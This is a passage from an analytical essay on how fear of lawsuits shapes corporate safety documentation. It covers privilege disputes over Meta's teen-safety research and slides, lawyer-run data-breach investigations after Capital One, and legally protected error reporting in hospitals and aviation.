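The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice had urged the appeals court to step in. They argued that nearly all advice on reducing legal risk makes an opponent's case harder to prove, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability could cover much of what company lawyers do. They considered Williams's second reason just as dangerous, because plaintiffs often allege fraud and she had not explained how messages between employees helped Meta deceive the public. LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, adds that she identified no crime or fraud that Meta had engaged the lawyers to further.

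The critics are persuasive on these points. If a lawyer had told Dana Ortiz to leave the burning garage out of her memo at Larkfield, few people would have called that fraud. Williams could answer that Larkfield faced no lawsuit when Ortiz wrote, while Meta was already in court. But employees may word new documents cautiously even when their company is already in court.

The brief's prediction about the consequences is less well supported. The two groups expect managers to hesitate before consulting lawyers and warn that companies may "self-censor internal or external communications". They rely on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Upjohn* and on a 1999 law review article. They cite no survey or example of a company that changed its behaviour, though they were writing only three months after the first ruling.

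Their warning also does not fit this case well. By Williams's account, the disputed advice was to leave things out. If her ruling discouraged lawyers from giving such advice, Meta's slides and studies would contain more information. But General Motors employees stopped taking notes because of a rumour about what lawyers wanted, and a frank talk with a lawyer might have corrected them. A weaker privilege could therefore increase or reduce safety documentation, depending on whether a company's lawyers spend more time cutting records or reassuring employees who are afraid to make them.

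The complaint about unpredictability is harder to dismiss. Within three months, three courts ruled on the same four documents, and one disagreed with the other two. An employee writing a message in 2022 could not have known which court would read it.

### The slides for Instagram's head

The federal lawsuits went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued together, and the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were tried first. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had held Apple in contempt the year before, presided. A jury heard the evidence, but its verdict would be advisory, and she would decide the facts herself. MLex (2026) describes in detail an internal chat that the states showed the jury on 25 August, having obtained it in full only that day.

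On 7 July 2023, members of Instagram's teen well-being team were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. A company lawyer began editing the slides, and at least five more lawyers soon joined in. The edits replaced the team's statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media with one that they "care deeply" about it.

The lawyers also removed figures on what Instagram showed to teenagers. Teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the rate adults did, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. A lawyer for the states suggested that nobody had made these figures public before the trial.

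One team member complained that the lawyer was "tearing apart some of our strongest slides." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, thought the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions" and asked whether the lawyers wanted the team to share the slides at all.

Meagan Palatino, a colleague, guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. That guess is weak evidence of what the lawyers intended, but Palatino later pasted in an instruction from an in-house lawyer, which is much stronger evidence. For anyone at Eulenstein's level or higher, the lawyer wanted the deck "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam."

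Another colleague in the chat, Cristina Foung, thought the purpose was "to avoid more facebook files," meaning newspaper stories like those based on Frances Haugen's leak, while the first employee had pointed to a lawsuit. The lawyer's message mentions litigation, and the states' investigation of Meta was well advanced when the lawyer wrote it. This is clearer evidence that fear of lawsuits changed a safety document than anything in the executives' 2021 emails, which discussed leaks and press coverage.

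The chat is almost certainly Document 4. Its date is the latest in the range Williams gave for the four documents. It concerns slides for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, and "button up" is among the phrases she quoted. The court orders identify the documents by number and omit the employees' names, so this is an inference from matching details.

### Legal advice or business advice

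Gonzalez Rogers opened up the chat on different grounds from Williams. She overruled a magistrate judge who had protected the redacted passages, holding that they contained business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not cover. Ashley Simonsen, a lawyer for Meta, protested vigorously. Williams had assumed that the documents were privileged, so needed a finding of probable misconduct to get past the privilege. Gonzalez Rogers never reached the question of misconduct and did not suggest that Meta's lawyers had furthered a fraud.

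Gonzalez Rogers had explained her view four days earlier, when Meta tried to stop Jason Sattizahn, the former virtual-reality researcher, from testifying about its lawyers. Federal courts in California decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She thought that lawyers who comment on ongoing research are mainly giving business advice, which is not privileged "even when it involves risk." She would decide message by message, and she protected one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that research on headsets was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. In Los Angeles, where state law sets a different test, Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony.

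Privilege for a lawyer's advice would not extend to the research itself. In Gonzalez Rogers's example, a lawyer privately tells a researcher to change report A, and the company publishes the new version as A1. The researcher may still testify about what was in A. *Upjohn* drew the same distinction.

Her ruling on the chat is open to an objection. The lawyer's phrase "litigation exposure risk" is good evidence that lawsuits influenced the slides, but it is also Meta's best argument that the lawyer was giving legal advice. A company that asks its lawyers how to reduce its exposure in a pending investigation seems to be asking a legal question. David Levine, a law professor quoted by the Daily Journal, calls the distinction a "judgment call."

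If other judges follow Gonzalez Rogers, a company will gain much less by assigning a lawyer to every sensitive study, because its opponents will be able to read many of the lawyer's comments without proving misconduct. The day before jurors saw the chat, the states asked Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. They argued that it seemed "logically impossible" that Meta had described the wrong standard in only one document, as Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reported.

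### What the executives saw

When the states' lawyers confronted Mosseri with the chat, he answered, "This is all news to me." He said he had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information, and that legal review let experts weigh in on complicated questions. He may have meant that he hadn't known about the editing, or that he hadn't known the figures. If he had never learned how much more often teenagers saw content about eating disorders, the edits had kept a serious problem from the person best placed to fix it.

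Fogu testified that the figures did reach the executives. If the lawyers took something out at the beginning of the deck, he said, "we made sure to have it later in the deck." Anyone with the original and final slides can check whether the figures were moved or removed. He also said that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with his alarm at the edits in 2023.

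Fogu's best argument was that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, a bundle of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Moira Penza, a lawyer for Meta, also showed jurors a 2023 email in which the team told Mosseri and Eulenstein that it was looking beyond what regulators would soon require. On this account, the edits did not stop Meta from acting. They may still have delayed or weakened the protections, but there is no way to know what would have happened if the team had presented the original slides.

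The law gives companies more reason to worry about what executives read than about what designers write. In California, for example, a plaintiff can win punitive damages from a company only by showing that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. The lawyer's instruction applied to "Max or higher," though it may have had a different purpose. Executives at that level are also the people who can order a fix, and they are less likely to order one if the version they read omits the worst figures.

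Instagram's employees still wrote bluntly despite legal review. A 2023 document called the company's strategy of leaving safety tools optional "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Surveys showed that only 33% of teenagers knew about the "Take a Break" tool and 44% about "Quiet Time." Another document said of Meta's response to regulators, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." It listed Fogu as its lead author, though he said he could not remember writing it.

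Jurors saw all of these. Mosseri objected to the emphasis on low usage figures for a feature meant to encourage breaks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Lawyers had softened one presentation, but the states had plenty of other evidence.

### A settlement and two verdicts

The trial ended the next day, 26 August, when the states announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states and would add safety features, including a "hard cap" on daily time limits (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

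The timing is weak evidence that the chat forced Meta to settle, because 47 states could hardly have agreed on such terms overnight and Meta had other reasons to avoid a judgment. Zuckerberg was due to testify, and Meta had told the court that the first four states were seeking $1.4 trillion in potential penalties.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) lists the District of Columbia among the parties. If the settlement also ends the District's own lawsuit, no court there will decide whether Meta's lawyers actually helped it commit fraud. The settlement also makes an appeal of the ruling on business advice unlikely in the states' case.

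Two juries had already found against Meta in March. On 24 March, jurors in New Mexico found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm. *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal.

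On 25 March, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a plaintiff known as K.G.M. $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. That award is much smaller than the others, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Appeals in California often take more than a year, so the March verdict may not settle Meta's liability.

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* attributes both verdicts to internal documents, arguing that discovery "is where the cases were won." This is plausible, especially for the punitive half of the Los Angeles award. But the New Mexico jurors also saw evidence from the attorney general's investigation, which Meta could not have avoided by doing less research.

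The verdicts and the settlement are separate from a $25 billion penalty that a jury imposed on Meta in October over Facebook's privacy practices in the Cambridge Analytica affair. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) adds that penalty to the $17 billion, but the privacy case did not concern harm to teenagers. Meta believes it will win on appeal.

In Oakland, the lawyers' edits themselves became evidence. Jurors heard the figures about eating disorders anyway, and they also heard that lawyers had removed them from slides meant for Mosseri. An edit can backfire like this only if it comes to light, and this one did because employees complained about it in writing and the states kept fighting for the complete chat. A general counsel could still conclude from the youth-harm cases that a company is safer with less research.

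The settlement did not end the lawsuits by families and school districts, whose lawyers are now challenging Meta's privilege claims. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported that in September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its claims on 300 documents again. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse," citing as an example Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," the abbreviation lawyers use in privilege logs. The hats prove very little, and the number of claims Meta drops after the review will be better evidence.

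## Data-breach investigations run by lawyers

After a data breach, an American company often calls a lawyer before anyone has started to investigate, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, conducted in 2020. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites that figure. It is the most systematic study of how the risk of having to hand over documents in a lawsuit affects record-keeping at technology firms.

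A full forensic report explains how the intruders got in, which defences failed and what the company should repair. Engineers need it to prevent another attack, and customers whose data the intruders stole could use it to prove negligence.

### How the lawyer takes charge

Suppose that hackers steal customer records from Larkfield, the invented scooter company, which has insurance against cyberattacks. The response might go like this:

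1. Larkfield calls its insurer's emergency number, and a law firm answers. The lawyer who takes over is known as a breach coach.
2. The lawyer recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. Some lawyers insist on a firm that has never worked for the client.
3. Larkfield, the lawyer and the forensic firm sign a three-way contract, which states that the investigation will help the lawyer give legal advice. If the forensic firm was already monitoring Larkfield's network, the lawyer usually ends the old contract and writes a new one.
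4. The lawyer joins any conversation about what went wrong. Larkfield's technical staff may have to leave a call once they have answered the investigators' questions.
5. The investigators present their findings by telephone or on a few slides. The lawyer may then ask for a written report, replace it with a legal memo, or tell the investigators not to write one.

These steps help the lawyer argue later that attorney-client privilege or work-product protection covers the investigation, but they can also slow it down. Evidence on a hacked computer may disappear within hours, and one investigator complained that it could be gone "by the time you finish monkeying around with the lawyer."

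### Capital One and Clark Hill

In July 2019 the bank Capital One announced that an intruder had taken data about roughly 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians. Capital One had employed Mandiant, a forensic firm, since 2015 to respond quickly to attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Judge rules Capital One must hand over Mandiant's forensic data breach report*. The day after it discovered the breach, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. A new agreement among the three companies put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction, but Mandiant's services were almost identical to those in the old contract.

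Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, who passed it to Capital One. About fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm eventually received it (Willkie, 2020). The bank had first paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses and relabelled the cost as "Legal" in December 2019.

Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report. A magistrate judge ordered the company to produce it in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June. The district judge considered only work-product protection, according to The National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. To qualify, Capital One had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit. It could not, because a bank that has lost the records of 100 million people needs to know how it happened whether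 or not anyone sues. Capital One did not appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*.

Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers had attacked, seemed to have a better claim to withhold its forensic report, but in January 2021 a federal judge in Washington ordered the firm to produce it. Clark Hill's outside lawyers had hired the forensic consultant Duff & Phelps after the breach and directed its work (Peretti, Knight and Poole, 2021). Clark Hill said a different supplier was handling the ordinary business investigation, but the judge found no evidence that this supplier had investigated the incident at all. Clark Hill had also shared the Duff & Phelps report with its technical staff and the FBI, and the report contained "pages of specific remediation advice" (ruling quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). The judge decided that Clark Hill had wanted expertise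 in cybersecurity more than legal advice. Clark Hill also sells advice on breaches, and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found it on the panels of five insurers.

Under these rulings, the features that make a report useful to engineers also make it easier for plaintiffs to obtain. Courts treat advice on repairs, wide circulation among technical staff and an investigator who already knows the network as signs of a business purpose, so a lawyer who wants to protect the report has a reason to avoid all three. The district judge in Capital One dismissed concerns about the effect on security and suggested that companies use different suppliers, contracts or teams for legal and business work.

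### The case law up to 2026

Other courts have weighed similar facts and reached different results.

| Case | How the company arranged the investigation | Did the court protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Separate teams for the business and for the lawyers | Yes, the lawyers' version |
| Experian (2017) | The report went first to outside lawyers, and the company's response team got a redacted copy | Yes |
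| Premera (2017) | Mandiant kept the same task but began reporting to lawyers | No |
| Marriott (2021) | IBM, already a supplier, signed a new contract to help lawyers with regulators and expected lawsuits | Yes, although it included recommendations |
| Rutter's (2021) | The contract asked the investigators to find out whether a breach had happened at all | No |

Running two investigations, as Target did, is expensive. Target had a special reason to do it, because the payment-card companies required an independent investigation that plaintiffs could obtain anyway. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege.

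More recent rulings have gone against companies that shared breach analyses. In 2023 a federal court in New Jersey held that giving a shorter analysis to potential opponents had waived work-product protection for the full report on the American Medical Collection Agency breach. In 2024 the same court counted the wide circulation of an investigator's analysis against Samsung.

In 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled more favourably for companies. FirstEnergy, an electricity company, had investigated its own part in a bribery scandal. The court protected the investigation because the threat of litigation had prompted it, even though it also served business purposes. In The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), four lawyers who defend companies after breaches argue that the same reasoning should cover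 forensic reports. They may be right, but FirstEnergy's investigation did not concern a cyberattack, and courts outside the Sixth Circuit's four states need not follow the decision.

Debevoise & Plimpton's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) advises companies to leave repairs out of the investigators' contract. The firm, which Capital One had hired to direct Mandiant's investigation, also describes a "Catch-22" in hiring investigators before an attack. Doing so is good security practice because the investigators get to know the network, but a court may treat the earlier relationship as evidence that their later work was ordinary business.

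### Sixty-nine interviews

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and *Lessons Lost* both draw on interviews with 28 breach lawyers, 20 forensic investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. The interviewers were Schwarcz, a law professor; Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy; and two computer scientists, Woods and Rainer Böhme. They conducted the interviews between 2020 and 2022, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

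The researchers looked for interviewees by checking the panels of 24 cyber insurers and contacting the law firms that appeared on more than two. They also emailed the heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms, advertised on a professional networking site and asked interviewees to suggest others. They reached people at 70% of the law firms and 65% of the forensic firms that worked with more than two insurers. They did not interview in-house lawyers, who seldom specialise in breaches. This is an important omission because in-house lawyers see what a company does with the investigators' advice after the breach coach has left.

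The researchers sent their findings to the interviewees for correction. They also tested twelve general statements about the insurance market in an online workshop. They dropped the statement that companies often replace investigators midway after several participants contradicted it.

### Reports that nobody writes

About half of the 23 lawyers in the main round of interviews routinely told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

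Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling for the decline in written reports. One had obtained them in about 75% of cases before the ruling and now did without them in more than 75%. Another had not received any since, "because I tell them not to." These are individual recollections, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But they are better evidence of motive than anything from General Motors, because the lawyers themselves admit giving the instruction and name the ruling that prompted it. General Motors employees had only a rumour about what lawyers wanted.

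Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had strong defences or when nobody was likely to sue. Several avoided commissioning one when the findings were especially bad. The companies with the most to learn are therefore the least likely to receive a written explanation, and the reports that do exist over-represent well-defended companies.

When lawyers do allow a report, they help write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Some editing is reasonable, because drafts can make broad accusations (one described "a pervasive culture of non-compliance" at a company) and early guesses about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive immediately blamed the IT director's hacked computer, but timestamps showed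 that the attack had started before anyone hacked it.

Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. One lawyer described investigators who propose nine repairs to a client that makes only three. If a later attack exploits a flaw that one of the other six would have fixed, the list becomes evidence that the client ignored expert advice. It would hurt the client as much as Dana Ortiz's battery memo would have hurt Larkfield if nobody there had answered it. The client could avoid this by making all nine repairs, but the lawyer has more control over the list than over the client's spending.

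Most of the lawyers thought that clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice. Investigators generally disagreed, as did a sizable minority of the lawyers. One investigator pointed out that a client may need to block 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read aloud. Staff who heard the advice may leave before the company has finished the work. IT managers also use written reports to persuade their superiors to pay for repairs, which they cannot do if the advice reaches only the lawyer.

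Some lawyers replied that investigators' recommendations are often boilerplate meant to sell more services. Both groups have a financial interest in this argument, since investigators sell reports and breach lawyers are paid to help keep the findings confidential.

### Risk assessments before a breach

Companies also hire experts to look for weaknesses before an attack. They may audit a network or try to break into it, which is called a penetration test. Courts seldom protect the results from disclosure, because no lawsuit is expected at the time and the work is part of running a business. Premera, a health insurer, failed to keep its 2013 and 2014 security audits out of a lawsuit over a 2015 breach.

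If a lack of protection alone stopped people from writing things down, these assessments should be the worst affected. Lawyers do interfere with them. One lawyer disliked assessments full of red warnings, calling them "like a plaintiff's dream," and told a firm with terrible results to leave its report as a draft. Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. This is worse than mild wording because the client may not learn how weak its defences are.

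But most interviewees thought that fear of lawsuits rarely deterred companies from testing or improving their security. One lawyer reasoned that an assessment was unlikely to identify the flaw that later caused a breach, and that better security was worth the risk. A few worried that it might deter some clients. Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that fear of lawsuits had little effect on security work before a breach.

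The difference fits the calculation that Larkfield faced with its battery test. A repair made before an attack might prevent both the attack and a lawsuit, though the lawsuit is still a remote possibility. After an attack, a lawsuit is much more likely, a repair can only prevent the next breach, and a lawyer is in charge. The interviews therefore support the claim that the risk of having to hand over documents in a lawsuit discourages companies from recording why something has already gone wrong. They count against the broader claim that this risk stops companies from looking for problems in the first place.

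### What insurers and regulators do not see

Insurers handle enough attacks to learn which defences work, but they almost never receive written findings. Woods and colleagues report that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Lawyers sometimes present slides to insurers without letting them keep copies or take screenshots. When ransomware losses rose sharply in 2020, an underwriter redesigned their insurer's model, in the underwriter's words, "from my understanding and not from real data."

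Lawyers fear that showing a report to an insurer would waive privilege. No court had squarely decided that question when the researchers wrote. Some lawyers also worry that the insurer would use the report to deny the claim or raise the premium. Insurers mostly accept the secrecy because they would also have to pay for a lawsuit. There are exceptions, including a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it received the report.

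Insurers helped create this system by sending much of their work to a few law firms. Four firms, 6% of those on the panels, held 38% of the relationships with insurers, and the most popular, Mullen Coughlin, worked with about 80% of the insurers. Investigators depend on these firms for future business, and a lawyer at one prominent firm said that investigators do whatever the firm tells them.

Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to forbid written reports, even though they tended to handle smaller breaches that posed less risk of an expensive lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that self-interest may be partly why, since the promise of privilege keeps lawyers in charge of work that technicians could otherwise lead.

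Regulators' success in getting information depends on their power over the company. A state insurance regulator could usually get it by threatening an insurer's licence, and one lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission to preserve the client's relationship with it. Many lawyers thought cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission was not worthwhile, because they considered it either too understaffed to act or harsh whether or not a company cooperated. Another regulator had almost given up asking for reports, because "most of the time they're not writing a report, and that's a shame." That regulator could often establish without a report whether a company had broken the law, so the lack of reports limited what others could learn more than it hindered enforcement.

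### How much the interviews can prove

Interviews can show what lawyers tell investigators and why, but not how common each practice is across the industry. The researchers also did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches or took longer to contain them. *Lessons Lost* adds data on insurers' panels, but it uses the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the findings about reports.

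In their conference slides for *Lessons Lost*, Woods and colleagues call the net effect of lawyer-led investigations "hard to evaluate." Lawyers know which customers a company must notify, and they can coordinate specialists in a crisis. Companies were also bad at learning from attacks for reasons other than lawyers' involvement. The US government's guide to handling security incidents describes learning and improving as one of the most frequently omitted parts of the job.

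Law firms' published advice supports the interviewees' accounts. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* tells companies to consider "whether a written report should be prepared" at all. Woods told The Stack that the extreme American approach is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. That is what one would expect if lawsuits were the main cause of the approach, though nobody has measured the difference.

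The lawyers also worried about leaks, bad publicity and regulators, but some of their precautions make sense only as protection against a legal demand for documents. For example, paying investigators from the legal budget would not stop an employee from leaking the findings to a newspaper.

Lawyers may also exaggerate the risk of a lawsuit. Most breaches never lead to one, and many of the lawsuits that are filed end before discovery. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, now generate many of the insurance claims and are less likely to lead to a lawsuit than thefts of personal data. Breach lawyers developed their methods for data theft and still use them. Companies may therefore have given up useful reports partly because of lawsuits that were never likely, and gained very little in return.

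### Protecting the investigation but disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the response to a cyberattack. A breach would trigger it, whether or not the company hired a lawyer, and it would cover messages among the company's engineers. The company could show its report to an insurer, auditor or regulator without losing protection. Work done before the breach would remain open to discovery. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, had earlier proposed privileges that would also cover work before a breach. The interviews, however, gave little sign that such work needed protection.

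Schwarcz and colleagues would add a restriction modelled on Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which prevents a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove fault. If Larkfield changes its charging software after the garage fire, the homeowner cannot use the change to prove that the old software was defective. The homeowner may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible, if Larkfield denies that one was. The rule exists because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault.

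A rule like Rule 407 for breaches would stop plaintiffs from arguing that a company's new security measures prove the old ones were inadequate. It would not protect a list of nine recommendations when the company had carried out only three, because Rule 407 covers only measures actually taken. The privilege would protect the report containing those recommendations. The rule would also cover facts that the privilege might not, such as whether the company started requiring a second form of identification at login.

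On their own, these protections would make it harder for customers to prove that a company had been careless, so the researchers want companies to disclose specified facts about every severe breach. Their model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires operators in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The required facts include the systems affected, the estimated dates, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place. A more ambitious version would have independent firms or automated tools preserve server logs and other raw evidence for plaintiffs.

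Two laws that predate the researchers' proposal, the 2022 act and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, let a company give certain information to the federal government without waiving privilege. Neither law protects the company's own investigation from a plaintiff who requests it. Breach lawyers still do not appear to have the proposed privilege, since Debevoise & Plimpton's May 2026 guide relies entirely on attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

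The proposal's main weakness is that a company would still choose much of what it disclosed. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that analyses nobody runs are "lost to time," so they prefer independent collection of evidence. That would cost more and require someone to hold large amounts of sensitive data.

Repeat breaches pose a harder problem. Suppose hackers breach Larkfield twice, the second time through a weakness that investigators described after the first. The new privilege would apparently protect the investigators' report, because it is part of the response to the first breach. But the report is also the best evidence customers suing over the second breach could use to show that Larkfield knew about the danger and did nothing. Mandatory disclosure would help only if it covered the warnings Larkfield had received as well as the technical facts of each attack, and covering those warnings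 would again give lawyers a reason to keep recommendations out of writing.

Insurers already choose the investigators and pay their fees, so they could obtain some of the missing reports without any new law. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers ask investigators to document minor incidents that are unlikely to end in court. This would leave out the largest breaches.

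## Hospitals and airlines: safety reports protected from lawsuits

The privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues propose for breach investigations resembles one that American hospitals already have. The hospital privilege has its origins in *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The report estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It recommended that hospitals collect and study reports of their mistakes, and warned that staff would not report them if plaintiffs could obtain those reports. In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act so that staff could report mistakes without fear of this.

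### What the 2005 Act protects

The Act relies on patient safety organisations, which gather reports of errors from several hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. Hospitals choose whether to take part. Those that do gain protection for "patient safety work product," which the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines as:

- reports, data and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it;
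- material that the organisation develops in its own safety work;
- the deliberations and analysis of the system a hospital uses to collect information for the organisation.

Plaintiffs cannot obtain this material in discovery or use it at trial, in state or federal court. A prosecutor can use it only if a judge first reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a hospital, doctor or patient faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure.

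Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike. The Act protects the nurse's report to the hospital's safety system and the hospital's analysis of the vials. It does not protect the patient's chart, the bills or any other original record, even if the hospital sends copies to a patient safety organisation. The patient's lawyer can still question the nurse under oath about the dose, much as the IRS could question Upjohn's employees about payments.

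Unlike attorney-client privilege, this protection does not require a lawyer to be involved. The hospital can also show the analysis to every doctor and pharmacist on its staff without losing the protection, whereas Capital One's wide circulation of its breach report counted against the company.

### Two sets of records

Many states require hospitals to report serious injuries, so courts have had to decide what happens when a hospital uses one document as both a state report and a protected safety report. The federal health department's position is that hospitals must meet their state duties with records that the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act does not protect (*Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, Federal Register, 2008).

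Kentucky's highest court ruled in 2014 that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold the kind of incident report that state rules required. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, lawyers for the doctors in the case, Thro, Butler, Phillips and colleagues (2015), asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that Congress had protected such information "regardless of contrary state law." The Court declined to hear the case.

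Florida went further in 2004, when its voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of "adverse medical incidents," including incidents that harmed other people. Jean Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital on behalf of his sister Marie, who had suffered a severe neurological injury, and asked for such records starting from three years before her treatment. The hospital handed over the reports that state law required and two about Marie, but withheld its other incident reports. Pariente (2017), in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that a hospital cannot shield records from patients simply by choosing to put them in its safety system.

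In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an article for the American Medical Association, Parks warned that making safety reports available to litigants can discourage people from sharing them. One way to test this would be to compare how often Florida's hospital staff reported errors before and after 2004.

Federal judges have been more favorable to hospitals. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, fired a doctor named Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. Loux sued for discrimination and asked for files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. In *Loux v. Baycare Medical Group* (2023), a judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ordered the group to produce the files because BayCare used them for several purposes. He complained that BayCare's "blanket of privilege" would stop anyone in Loux's position from finding colleagues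 to compare herself with.

A federal appeals court reversed the order in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (Brasher, 2024). The court held that the Act does not require a hospital to keep a document solely for a patient safety organisation, and that BayCare had met its duties to the state with separate documents. The trial judge then read the files privately and upheld the privilege, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

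These rulings encourage a hospital to keep a basic set of records for the state and a fuller set for itself, and an injured patient may see only the basic set. Protection for staff is also incomplete, because the department's rules let a hospital use protected files to discipline its own doctors. The Act forbids punishing people for reporting an error in good faith, but not for the error itself. The Act therefore does little for a surgeon who fears the hospital's managers more than a jury.

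### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

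A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. The analysts then remove the names and return the part of the form that identified the sender. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally and reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

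NASA keeps the account of the danger in each of these reports and discards only the identity of the person who described it, so a plaintiff's lawyer would struggle to connect a report to a particular flight or pilot. Google's disappearing chats also left plaintiffs with little to use, but the information in them was lost.

Many airlines run their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union review reports together. Federal law limits the FAA's ability to release these reports to the public, but it does not protect them from disclosure in lawsuits, and judges have disagreed about whether courts should. A federal court in Florida protected American Airlines' reports in 1997, in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. A federal court in Kentucky refused to protect Comair's reports in 2008, after a Comair jet had taken off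 from the wrong runway in Lexington and crashed, killing 49 people.

Accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board are protected differently. Federal law bars both plaintiffs and airlines from using any part of a report as evidence in a suit for damages. The report is public, but the rule keeps a jury from relying on the Board's opinion about what caused a crash. Lawyers may still use the investigators' separate factual reports and question the investigators about what they found. The rule may make airline employees, who often assist the Board, more candid, but its clearest effect is to keep the Board out of disputes over damages.

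### Does protection bring in more reports?

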